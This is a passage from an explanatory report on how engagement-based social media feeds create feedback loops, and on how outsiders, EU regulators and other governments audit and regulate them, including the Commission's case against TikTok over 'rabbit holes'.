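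The new signals also had measurement problems. The team dropped a model meant to detect nuance because it mostly detected the length of comments. A feed trained to maximise that model's "nuance" score would have filled up with long comments.

### X's changes in 2026

X made the clearest recent change to a working feed. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) reports that in July 2026 X began giving more visibility to posts between people who follow each other. Nikita Bier, then its head of product, said that without this, replies had felt like a battleground with strangers. In a later response on X to the study of values, Bier told 404 Media readers that the company knew angry replies were bringing people more of the same. He said that multiplying the reply prediction by 15 for friends' posts had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude.

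With the invented weights, a friend's pleasant post would now score 0.10 + 15 × 0.10 = 1.60, compared with 0.35 for a stranger's provocative one. A friend's provocative post would score higher still, at 4.55. The change favours people the user knows, but it still rewards posts the user is likely to reply to. X has apparently not published data to support Bier's figure. *Twitter Thoughts For You* used an AI model to count the first 300 posts in one feed before and after the change, and found that the share from followed accounts had risen from 27% to 37%. That fits the change X described, but it covers only one person's feed, and the count did not measure anger.

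### What it costs, and for how long

Cunningham and colleagues collected several tests that lasted long enough to compare early and later effects on use:

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube lowers "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the holdout group after three months |
| Facebook removes some quality signals for a random group | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
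| Facebook tries a mostly chronological feed (2018) | Time spent down 3% after ten days | Still falling when the test ended |
| Twitter keeps a group on a chronological feed from 2016 | No figure given | About 38% fewer posts viewed a day, according to a 2022 paper |

Filtering out junk reduced engagement at first but later increased it, perhaps because people slowly tire of a feed full of clickbait. Similarly, after YouTube switched from clicks to watch time in 2012, clicks fell at first and retention later improved. Giving up personalised ranking also reduced engagement, but that loss did not fade.

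Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after a test of one or two weeks. Based on tests that short, YouTube would have rejected its tabloid filter, and Facebook would have removed its quality signals. A company that stops measuring too early can therefore end up with a worse feed, even by its own commercial standards.

These examples may be unusually favourable. Some come from leaked documents, but others come from companies describing their successes, and companies are less likely to publicise a quality signal that permanently reduced viewing. Benefits to users are also easier to find in narrow measures than in broad ones. Changes in ranking usually shift well-being or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Platforms have had more success with specific problems, such as strangers contacting teenagers.

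### Rivals, values and the network itself

A platform that makes its feed less engaging may lose users to one that doesn't. The chronological tests show that this risk is real, and Instagram users who lost the ranked feed in 2020 spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. But most of the proposals here add a term to the engagement score instead of replacing it. Milli and colleagues don't want to abandon engagement, since survey answers are much scarcer than clicks. Changes that help society but permanently reduce time spent on the platform and revenue are harder, because no company has much reason to make them alone. A legal limit on engagement signals, like the kind considered in the section on European law, would bind its rivals too.

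Another objection is that somebody has to choose the values. A penalty for moral outrage would reduce the reach of a campaigner with good reason to be outraged. Surveys don't fully solve this, because the company writes the questions. Some platforms experimented with wording until they found an innocuous question whose answers would justify demoting content they already considered bad. Bridging-based ranking lets users judge each post, but someone still decides which division to bridge, and a country may be divided by religion or language as well as by party.

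Supporters reply that engagement ranking also involves a choice of values, though a less visible one. Someone at X had to decide how many likes a reply is worth. Letting users set their own priorities would be fairer, but most would never open the settings. When Instagram let people hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when the counts were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden. Whoever chooses the default in practice chooses the feed for most people, so the defaults should at least be public.

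The most radical objection is that ranking isn't the main problem. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a platform where 500 users, each a language model playing an American with realistic demographics and politics, could post, repost and follow one another. After 10,000 steps, about 92% of follower links connected people on the same political side, 10% of users had at least three-quarters of the followers, and more partisan users had slightly more influence. They conclude that these problems can arise without a recommendation algorithm.

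That description isn't quite right, because half of each simulated feed came from accounts the user didn't follow, and the system favoured posts with many reposts, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. When the researchers showed these posts in chronological order instead, the most-followed user had 56 followers rather than 203. Inequality in followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51 on the Gini scale, where 1 means that one user has all the followers. So the ranking caused much of the inequality. However, political sorting did not fall, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger. The simulation therefore supports the objection about sorting, but not about the concentration of attention.

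Larooij and Törnberg tested five other remedies, in forms more extreme than a company would plausibly use. Bridging reduced sorting the most, but about 87% of links were still between people on the same side, and it concentrated attention on a few high-scoring posts. Showing people more posts from the other side had little effect, because they kept engaging with posts from their own side.

These results depend on a language model's portrayal of Republicans and Democrats, which may follow party lines more rigidly than people do. The simulation also measures who follows whom, not how people feel about each other, so it doesn't contradict the small drop in hostility among real users in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Simulations may be more useful for deciding what to try next. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses them to compare candidate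 changes before testing any on people, because browser-extension experiments are expensive and platforms increasingly restrict researchers' access.

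## How can outsiders check what a feed is doing?

To find out whether a feed has runaway effects, outsiders would need to follow the same users for months as the algorithm is retrained and compare them with similar people whose feeds worked differently. Both are hard when the system is private and its owner keeps changing it. X changed its penalty for "not interested" at least four times in the four months after it published its code.

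A loop that will run away and one that will settle can look almost the same at first, as in the swimming example, so a single snapshot of a feed isn't enough. Repeated snapshots help, but they don't identify the cause of a change. If angry posts went from 10% of a feed to 15% over six months, the cause could be the feedback loop, a new weight in the formula or an election campaign.

### What each method can detect

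| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Published code | Which actions the formula rewards, and by how much | What the trained model predicts, and how people respond |
| Artificial accounts | How the feed reacts to a fixed pattern of behaviour | How real people would behave, and whether they change |
| Donated data | What real users saw and did, sometimes over years | What they would have done with a different feed |
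| Browser-extension experiments | How a different ranking affects real people | Phone apps, and effects that appear only when everyone's feed changes |
| Internal documents | Results of experiments that only the company could run | Anything the company didn't study or nobody disclosed |
| Long-running holdout groups | How a year or more of design changes affects real people | Anything that both groups have in common |

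Outsiders learn the least about feedback loops from published code, because most of what determines a feed's order is in the trained model and the data behind it. Two platforms could run identical code and show quite different posts if their users had behaved differently. The code does show what the company has chosen to reward, which helps researchers decide what to test.

Users can download their own records and donate them to researchers. These records can cover phones, which browser extensions can't, but the people who volunteer may not be typical. An extension can change the feed as well as record it. The organisers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge collected everything participants saw on their algorithmic feeds over six months, about 196 million items, according to Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. Several team members are now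 building open-source recommender software for Bluesky and related apps, where outsiders can create their own feeds. Researchers could run experiments there without a company's cooperation, though Bluesky's users may not respond as TikTok's do.

Internal documents have supplied some of the best evidence so far, including details of Facebook's points system and TikTok's review of one boy's feed. But they reach the public through leaks and lawsuits, so outsiders can't choose what gets studied or ask for missing figures. Holdout groups would produce similar evidence regularly if companies had to publish the results.

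### A year-long comparison

A holdout group is a set of randomly chosen users whom a company exempts from changes to its system for a fixed period so that it can compare them with everyone else. Many platforms already have one. Most members never learn they are in one, and companies keep most of the results private. However, Meta has published a long-term comparison with users who saw no advertisements, and Twitter has published one with users who had no personalised feed.

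Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, want to make such comparisons compulsory. They wrote the report as a working group of 16 specialists at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which connects research on technology with policy. Under their proposal, each platform would start a new holdout group every year and leave its members on the current design for at least 12 months. It would then compare them with other users on three sorts of measure:

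- The share of users still active after one, six and twelve months.
- Surveys or interviews about good and bad experiences and overall satisfaction.
- Measures of wider benefit or harm, such as well-being or conflict.

Each company would publish the combined results, and an independent auditor would check the experiment every year. Companies could keep the individual changes secret, which should make the proposal easier for them to accept.

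A platform may make dozens or hundreds of changes to its recommender in a year, most of them after short tests. Requiring it to publish the combined effect of those changes is meant to change what product teams try to achieve. A year of changes that increased clicks but left people less satisfied would embarrass the company, so Moehring and colleagues expect companies to work harder on long-term satisfaction.

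A company could also make its new design look better than it is by neglecting the holdout group. For example, if engineers stopped retraining the models that serve those users, the users' feeds would get worse. The auditor would therefore need to inspect both versions of the system and check that the two groups contain similar people. The proposal would still let companies choose their own measures of well-being and conflict, preferably ones that outside researchers have validated.

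The holdout group also has to be large enough. Suppose 60% of users stay active for a year. On a platform with many millions of users, a holdout group of about 19,000 would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point. For a harm that affects one user in 1,000, the group would need nearly 800,000 people to give the same chance of detecting a 10% rise. Serious harm may be more common among minors and extremely heavy users, which is a good reason to include extra people from both groups, as the report recommends.

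Even a perfectly run experiment of this kind could miss a runaway loop. Because engineers keep retraining the models for both groups, the loop operates in both. If swimming went from 5% to 33% of everyone's feed, the comparison would show no difference. Starting a new holdout group each year has a similar drawback, because the feed has already affected the users in it.

A third group could reveal the loop. Its members might get a chronological feed, or a ranked feed that engineers had stopped retraining, as in the last test in the second section. The comparison would be imperfect because creators write for the ordinary ranking and their posts reach everyone, but it would come closer to revealing the loop than any other method in the table.

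### Who goes without the safeguard?

TikTok's experiment, which left about 15 million Americans without a safeguard, shows what can go wrong with a holdout group.

*Better Feeds* deals with this through an exception. A company may also give the holdout group a change that is specifically meant to reduce direct and immediate harm, such as suicidal thoughts or the worsening of an eating disorder, if the change doesn't increase engagement or revenue. The exception is optional, so a company could withhold a safeguard from the group and still follow the guideline. It would be better to require companies to provide these safeguards, especially if the group contains extra teenagers.

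This exception means the experiment can't show whether the safeguard works, because everyone has it. An ineffective safeguard can do harm by making a company think it has solved the problem. A separate trial could compare the existing safeguard with a stronger one, so that nobody gets less protection than before. A company could also give users a new safeguard in stages, in random order, and compare those who already have it with those due to get it a few weeks later. That would reveal only effects that appear within those few weeks, but everyone would soon have the safeguard.

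Where neither design is possible, the company can at least keep the unprotected group small, exclude people at obvious risk and agree in advance when to stop. TikTok's group of 15 million was almost 20 times the size of the 800,000 in the example above. People in a holdout group can also be better off than other users, for example if they miss a year of changes that make the feed more compulsive.

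### Europe's annual audits

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires independent audits of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each must pay an auditor at least once a year to assess whether it has met its obligations under the law. According to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is not "positive", the auditor must include recommendations and a timetable. Auditors must also explain any part they were unable to check.

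Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) links the interest in verification to doubts about whether platforms' reports on themselves are reliable and complete. The first 19 audit reports came out at the end of 2024, and their verdicts looked severe. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) says 84% of the overall opinions were negative. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* reports that every company except Wikipedia received a negative opinion. In the second round, 19 of 23 services did.

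Readers can learn little about feeds from these headline verdicts. Only 11% of the opinions on individual obligations were negative in the first round and 6% in the second. The most common failure in the second round was in promptly telling people about decisions on content they had reported and how to challenge those decisions. On this obligation, 43% of reports contained a negative opinion. No platform got a negative opinion on recommender systems, although KPMG found that platforms still explained too little about how they weight different factors.

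A platform can do well in an audit of its recommenders without anyone measuring how its feed affects people. The relevant articles require it to describe the main factors in its ranking in "plain and intelligible language" and to make any choice of feeds easy to find. Auditors disagree on what would satisfy those rules, and a commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes comparing their findings as "comparing apples to artichokes".

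The audits also cover the broader duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the next section explains. Evidence of a runaway loop would belong in this part of the audit, but DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) found that auditors mostly checked paperwork, looking at whether a platform had a documented process and had matched each risk to a remedy. In the first round, X was the only company to get a negative opinion on these duties. For four other providers, auditors gave no opinion on some of the duties because the European Commission was already investigating. Ongoing investigations also kept auditors from giving Facebook and Instagram an overall opinion in the second round, so some services already under suspicion got incomplete audits.

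DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticised auditors for seeming reluctant to interpret the law or to assess risks in any depth, especially risks from recommenders. The think tank interface had warned in *Auditing Recommender Systems* that, without concrete guidelines, the law could encourage "audit-washing", in which a weak audit makes a company look more accountable than it is. Solarova and Pecher (2026) examined how auditors had tested compliance with three duties involving algorithms, and wrote that little is known about whether the audits work. An auditor could find a company's risk assessment complete and properly filed without knowing whether its feed had narrowed.

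### Data for researchers

Article 40 could produce better evidence because it lets researchers ask their own questions. It covers two kinds of access. To get data that are already public, such as posts anyone can see, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and take only what they need to study systemic risks, according to the European Commission (2025).

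Access to internal data requires a longer procedure, which has been open since October 2025. Researchers apply through an online portal to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. They must show in detail that they meet the law's conditions, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), guidance from the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. *Regulating pressing systemic risks* explains that the coordinator examines the request before passing it to the platform.

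Platforms have to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but under the European Commission's detailed rules, researchers can also request data that isn't listed. This matters for studying feedback loops because a company is unlikely to list the most useful records, which would be logs of what a feed offered the same users over many months and the results of the company's own experiments.

Data access for vetted researchers has started slowly. Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for data from social media platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The main subjects were illegal content, advertising and AI features. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported the next day that nobody had yet obtained any data, although a Commission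 official said the process was improving.

The Commission has done more to enforce access to public data. It has opened several proceedings over researchers' access, accepted binding commitments from the shopping site AliExpress, and issued its first decision and fine under the DSA, against X. Public data can show which posts spread, but not which ones a particular person saw, so researchers couldn't trace a feedback loop from public data alone, even if platforms complied fully.

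### Retraining TikTok in America

The United States has overseen TikTok in an unusually direct way, though for a different reason. Congress feared that the Chinese government could use the feed to influence Americans covertly. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of the American service or face a ban. It also barred the American service from continuing to cooperate with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm.

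In January 2026, ByteDance transferred the service to a joint venture called TikTok USDS, in which it kept 19.9%. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15%. Fortune (2026) noted that the arrangement looked a lot like one ByteDance had proposed years earlier.

In its announcement, published by Silver Lake, the venture promises to "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud. The venture will also review the source code continually, with Oracle's help. So the company that runs the algorithm and one of that company's largest shareholders are the main parties checking it. ByteDance still owns the underlying technology and licenses it to the venture. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* argues that Oracle can audit the algorithm but can't change it on its own or block updates from ByteDance.

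Senator Edward Markey (2026), who had opposed the 2024 law but considers the security risk real, questioned these safeguards in a letter to the venture's president on 29 May. His first doubt was about the amount of code to review. TikTok's algorithms contain an estimated two billion lines, and a Justice Department official had cited Oracle's estimate that a review would take three years. Reviewers would have to check about 1.8 million lines a day while programmers kept changing the code.

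His second doubt is that even reviewers who could read everything might struggle to tell a malicious adjustment from an ordinary commercial one, because the two can look the same. A rule that reduces the reach of a category of video could be meant to limit spam or to bury criticism of China. A trained model may also decide which videos belong to the category, in which case the bias could come from its training examples and nothing in the code would look suspicious.

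Reviewing updates quickly enough is also a problem. Markey imagines ByteDance hiding a malicious change in an urgent security fix. The venture would have to either release the fix before reviewing it properly or leave users exposed during the review.

Testing the feed's output would avoid some of these difficulties. Researchers could compare how far videos on sensitive and neutral subjects spread after getting similar reactions from their first few thousand viewers. A consistent gap would help investigators decide where to look, though it would not prove who caused it.

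Markey also asked what "retraining" means, which models it covers, what data they learn from and when the new versions will go live. In a separate letter to Oracle, Markey (2026) asked whether the company would do any of the retraining or verify it, and complained that Oracle had refused repeated requests to brief his staff. He wanted answers from both companies by 18 June.

The government has since accepted the venture's account. In July, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that a ban on TikTok on federal devices no longer applied, giving as one reason that the venture had revised the algorithm. The evidence it cites is a letter from the venture's own general counsel, which describes the retraining as still under way. On 10 August, *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026), a memo from the White House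 budget director, withdrew his office's instructions for enforcing the ban.

Retraining on American data wouldn't remove the feedback loop, because the new model would still learn from people's reactions to videos that earlier versions recommended.

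## What does European law require of recommender systems?

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess what harm their feeds could do and reduce it, but European law doesn't tell companies what to train a recommender system to predict. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine platforms that fail to meet these requirements. On 6 November 2026, it used its powers under the Act to issue a preliminary finding that TikTok had not done enough about rabbit holes, a kind of feedback loop.

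### Five duties

Five articles of the Digital Services Act (DSA) are relevant when a 16-year-old girl lingers on a few videos about dieting and her feed fills with more of them.

Article 27 requires online platforms, except those of the smallest companies, to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ordering the feed, it must let users switch between them easily. The girl could learn from these terms that the time she spends on a video affects what she sees next, but not that her own feed had narrowed, because everyone gets the same explanation.

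Article 28 requires platforms open to minors to give them "a high level of privacy, safety, and security". This wording is vague, so in July 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines. They advise platforms to rely more on what children say they want to see than on how they behave. A year later, the Commission cited the guidelines in a preliminary finding about minors' accounts on TikTok and said the company should stop recommending minors' own videos to other people through the "For You" feed.

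The other three articles apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, including how their recommender systems contribute to them. These risks include harm to minors, public health, elections and people's mental well-being. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, which can include testing and adapting a recommender system. A company therefore has to find out whether its feed is harming teenagers, and act on the answer, even if none of them complains.

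Article 38 requires at least one version of each recommender system that is "not based on profiling", which means it doesn't use personal data to predict what a particular person will like. The girl could switch to a feed of videos that are popular in her country, for example, and her own viewing would no longer determine what she saw. But the loop in which widely shown videos become more popular could continue.

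The law does not make the alternative feed the default, and most people don't change their settings, so it protects fewer people than it could. Articles 34 and 35 are meant to protect people who are not helped by Articles 27 and 38 because they don't read the terms or look for another feed.

The maximum fine for breaking these rules is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The amount must reflect the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach, according to IT-Online. The Commission can also impose daily penalties on a company that ignores its decision. Its first fine under the DSA, against X in December 2025, was €120 million and did not concern ranking.

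### The case against the "For You" feed

According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. It alleges that TikTok breached Article 34 by not adequately assessing this risk and Article 35 by not taking effective measures against it.

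*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports on a briefing in which officials described their evidence. They had obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. They deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips and the "SkinnyTok" trend, which promotes thinness. One official called this the "least harmful" category of content.

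That choice makes the case unusual because the allegation is entirely about repetition. A moderator would have no reason to remove any of these videos.

The number of videos is weak evidence of how common the problem is. One person watching 400 videos a day, the typical figure in the Chinese sleep-reminder study, would get through 20,000 in 50 days. The strength of the sample depends on how many people or test accounts the videos came from, and on how the investigators chose them. The internal documents may be better evidence, because TikTok can measure how often feeds narrow across its whole user base.

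### Why the safeguards may not work

The Commission acknowledges that TikTok has some protections but has preliminarily found them ineffective. The main one, which TikTok calls dispersion, is meant to avoid showing a series of similar videos on themes that could become a problem when watched repeatedly. It appears to be the same sort of safeguard that TikTok withheld from a tenth of its American users in 2022. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes a press release in which the Commission says such measures don't reduce the frequency of similar recommendations enough. Spacing videos out doesn't necessarily reduce their number, since a system that never showed two dieting videos in a row could still fill half of the feed with them.

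Users can also refresh their feed to start again, but officials said this helps only briefly. A reset wouldn't change how users respond to videos, so a topic that steadily interests them, like swimming in the second section's example, would regain its share of the feed.

The third safeguard is the "not interested" button, which officials said stops working after a while. The Commission says this is because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over people's requests to see less of something. TikTok doesn't publish its formula, but an invented one shows how this could happen. Suppose a video's score is the number of seconds the user will probably watch, minus 10 for each time the user has tapped "not interested" on that theme in the past week. Without any taps, a dieting video scores 40 and a comedy clip scores 22. After one tap, the dieting video still ranks higher, with 30. A second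 tap lowers its score to 20, below the comedy clip, but a week later neither tap counts and its score is back to 40.

### What the Commission wants instead

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want. TikTok could also, for example, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. A Commission spokesman said that TikTok must change its business model in Europe to comply (quoted in Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*).

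Dropping viewing time would be a much bigger change than adding another button. On an app that plays one video at a time, every user produces viewing times just by watching, while far fewer press buttons or answer questions. TikTok would have less information about each person, and its recommendations would probably get worse at first. But a teenager who lingers on a distressing video, perhaps out of shock, would no longer be shown similar videos just because they lingered.

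If TikTok kept learning from likes and comments, the feedback loop would still exist, though it might be slower. Following explicit preferences isn't always safe either, because someone with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for dieting videos. For that person, a limit on repetition could matter more than a switch to stated preferences, so it makes sense that the Commission also objects to TikTok's weak dispersion of similar videos.

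No published study has tested any of these changes on TikTok. The platforms in the section on training mostly kept viewing time and added survey answers and user controls, so their tests are weaker evidence about what happens when a platform stops using viewing time. TikTok could try that change on a random group of adults and measure how narrow their feeds became and how satisfied they were.

### TikTok's answer

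TikTok rejects the findings. It called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted its platform's architecture and its commitment to safety, according to *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. TikTok also said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

That statement doesn't address the claim that the controls stop working. TikTok can now examine the Commission's evidence and reply in writing, and it may have data that helps its case. If people with dispersion switched on got far fewer long runs of dieting videos than a comparable group without it, it would be hard to argue that the safeguard is ineffective. The American experiment should have produced such a comparison, at least for the version of the safeguard that TikTok used in 2022.

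While TikTok prepares its defence, the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators. If the Commission still holds its view afterwards, it can issue a final decision. Reuters reports that a fine could come next year. But the Commission told journalists that TikTok had cooperated so far and that the aim was to fix the problem rather than punish the company. The Commission could therefore make promises from TikTok legally binding and close the case without ruling on whether engagement-based ranking broke the law.

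Even a final decision against TikTok would not establish that its feed has runaway effects. The Commission has to show that TikTok neglected a risk, which is easier than showing that the feed made anyone ill. The case also does not depend on whether the feedback loop keeps intensifying or stabilizes, since a feed that stabilized with half of its content about self-starvation would still be dangerous.

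### What TikTok wrote about itself

TikTok had already described much of this risk in the assessment it wrote for the Commission in 2025. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) compares that assessment with the law. TikTok uses the term "Concentrated Content" for repeated videos on one theme. It accepts that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeatedly watching similar videos may affect their well-being even if every video follows the rules.

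TikTok's measurement of the risk is weak because it gave one set of ratings to a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also covers extended use, dangerous challenges and comparing oneself with others. It rated these risks as medium-high in severity and likely to occur, with an overall risk of medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. These ratings don't show how much of the risk comes from the recommender system, or whether dispersion accounts for any of the improvement.

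TikTok partly based the lower rating on how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so, as Isola points out, the number of removals can't show whether it works. TikTok also reported how many people used its user controls, which doesn't show whether their feeds changed.

A more useful assessment would track what the feed shows after someone watches their first few videos on a theme. TikTok has the data to report, for example, how many 13- to 17-year-olds had a week in which more than a quarter of their videos were about weight loss, how long such periods lasted, and whether they were shorter with the safeguard than without it.

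Isola's criticism is about what TikTok disclosed, and the company may have better measurements that it left out. But investigators, who have seen unpublished internal documents, also concluded that TikTok had identified some of these problems without analysing them properly.

### Findings about addictive design

The European Commission's investigation of TikTok began in February 2024 and covers several subjects. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026) addresses infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender system together. The Commission alleges that constantly rewarding people with new videos puts their brains into "autopilot mode" and can lead to compulsive use.

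The Commission also said that TikTok's risk assessment disregarded useful warning signs, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. In its view, screen-time reminders were too easy to dismiss, and parental controls took time and skill to set up. It suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. TikTok called these findings "categorically false".

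The evidence for the addictive design case differs from the evidence for the rabbit hole case. Infinite scroll could keep someone watching videos on any subject, and a feed can narrow to one theme even if it stops after every 20 videos. The Commission based its view of addictive design on TikTok's internal data, published research and interviews with experts, among other things. How much removing infinite scroll would help is uncertain without a trial that changes only that feature.

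In July 2026 the Commission also reached preliminary findings against Meta on addictive design. It is separately investigating whether the recommender systems of Facebook and Instagram cause rabbit holes. The table shows the status of these cases as of November 2026.

| Company | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Transparency of advertising | Closed in December 2025 with binding commitments |
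| TikTok and Meta | Researchers' access to public data | Preliminary findings, October 2025 |
| TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary findings, February 2026 |
| TikTok | Protection of minors' accounts | Preliminary findings, July 2026 |
| Meta | Addictive design | Preliminary findings, July 2026 |
| TikTok | Rabbit holes | Preliminary findings, November 2026 |
| Meta | Rabbit holes | Under investigation |

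The Commission has closed only one case in the table, and that case is about advertising. Everything it has said about these companies' recommender systems is still an allegation.

### The KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act

On 17 September 2026 the Commission also proposed a law that would deal with children's feeds more directly, the EU KIDS Act ("Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy"). The Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* says the act "limits autonomous account creation" by children under 15 on certain social networks and video-sharing sites, with the same age limit across the EU.

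Another provision would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision, and called the case a "scene setter" for the law.

A ban on relying "solely" on engagement might require little of many platforms, because they already use some other signals. If the invented company in the section on training gave survey answers a weight of only 0.01, it would no longer be relying solely on engagement, but the provocative post would still come first. The ban would do more if regulators also set a minimum weight for the other signals or tested whether children's feeds had become less repetitive.

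The provision would also protect only users the platform knows are children. A 13-year-old who claims to be 19 would get an adult's feed, ranked partly by viewing time. The proposal's new age-check duties therefore matter for the ranking rule as well as the age limit.

The KIDS Act is not yet law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on it, and they can change or remove provisions. The Commission's allegations against TikTok are based on the existing DSA and do not depend on the outcome.

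The Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer protection law, is at an even earlier stage. The Commission had scheduled its draft for 11 November 2026. Two days earlier, Isola wrote that the law might require companies to give people accessible and effective ways to disable features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Such a rule would regulate the design of an app rather than the order of its videos. If people had to find the control themselves, most would probably never use it, so the rule would also be weaker than the Commission's demand that TikTok disable infinite scroll.

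### Vague duties, slow cases and secret tests

The DSA doesn't say how many similar videos are too many, so a company can't be sure in advance that its safeguards are "effective", and a regulator has a lot of freedom to decide afterwards that they weren't. The law is vague for a good reason. Any fixed number would be too strict for football and too lenient for self-harm, and platforms would design their feeds to stay just under it. Isola argues that the test should be whether a safeguard reduces how often and for how long people get recommendations that are harmful because they are repeated. If the Commission publishes a detailed final decision against TikTok, other companies will have a better idea of what it expects.

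Companies also write their own risk assessments, which gives them a reason to choose flattering measures. Regulators could write the assessments instead, but they know much less about a feed than the company that runs it. The Commission has let TikTok write its assessment first, then checked it against internal documents and separate tests. This seems reasonable for a company under investigation, but it does nothing about an equally poor assessment from a company the Commission hasn't yet investigated, and the annual audits have mostly checked paperwork.

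The Commission took more than two and a half years to reach its preliminary findings on rabbit holes, and the DSA sets no fixed deadlines for these cases. A company may change its algorithm many times in that period and have to defend a version it no longer uses. A teenager who was 14 when the investigation began could be an adult before it ends. Officials say they spent the time building some of the world's most advanced tools for such investigations. If so, later cases should be faster. The Facebook and Instagram case will be an early test.

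The Commission won't say exactly how those tools work because, officials argue, companies would learn to recognise the tests and behave better during them. That is a real danger, since a platform that knew which accounts belonged to investigators could give them a more varied feed than anyone else. TikTok has the right to examine and challenge the evidence, but outside researchers can't repeat a test they know nothing about. The Commission could publish what it measures and how it calculates the results while keeping the test accounts secret.

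The most political objection is that Europe's rules for platforms are censorship. The American government has made this criticism and threatened tariffs over the rules, according to PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case*. The rabbit hole case is especially open to this criticism because the investigators looked only at lawful videos. Officials reply that the case is not about removing content. Nobody would have to delete a video, and people could still search for it or follow the person who made it.

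Changing a ranking affects how many people see a lawful video, though TikTok's present ranking does too. The risk to free speech depends on which remedy TikTok adopts. A ranking that ignored viewing time would treat every subject alike. Stronger dispersion would require someone to decide which themes are risky and software to recognise them, and the software might group a young woman's account of recovering from anorexia with the diet tips that made her ill. Article 35 requires companies to consider how their measures affect fundamental rights, so TikTok would have to check for such mistakes as well as for repetition.

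## How else are feeds being regulated, and what are the objections?

Australia, New York and California have each passed a law under which personalised feeds can be turned off. In Australia, users will have to opt out themselves. In New York and California, children get an unpersonalised feed unless a parent agrees to a personalised one.

### Off switches and defaults

Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's press release on the draft, *My Feed, My Way* (2026), platforms will have to notify new and existing users over 16 that they can either keep personalised recommendations in their default feed or see only the friends and creators they follow. The platform must then respect that choice whenever the user opens the app.

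The switch doesn't exist yet. The Act only gives the communications minister, Anika Wells, the power to require it, and her department is still consulting on the rules, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026). The wider duty of care, which requires companies to assess and reduce risks much as European law does, starts after a 12-month transition.

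The government's description doesn't specify the order of the posts. Suppose the user in the second section's swimming example follows accounts that publish 500 posts a day, 25 of them about swimming, and has time to read 100. A chronological feed would show about five swimming posts. A feed that ranked the same 500 posts by predicted engagement could show all 25, making swimming a quarter of what the user saw. That share couldn't go higher unless the user followed more swimmers. Opting out would therefore limit the feedback loop, but only a chronological order would stop the feed from learning from the user's clicks.

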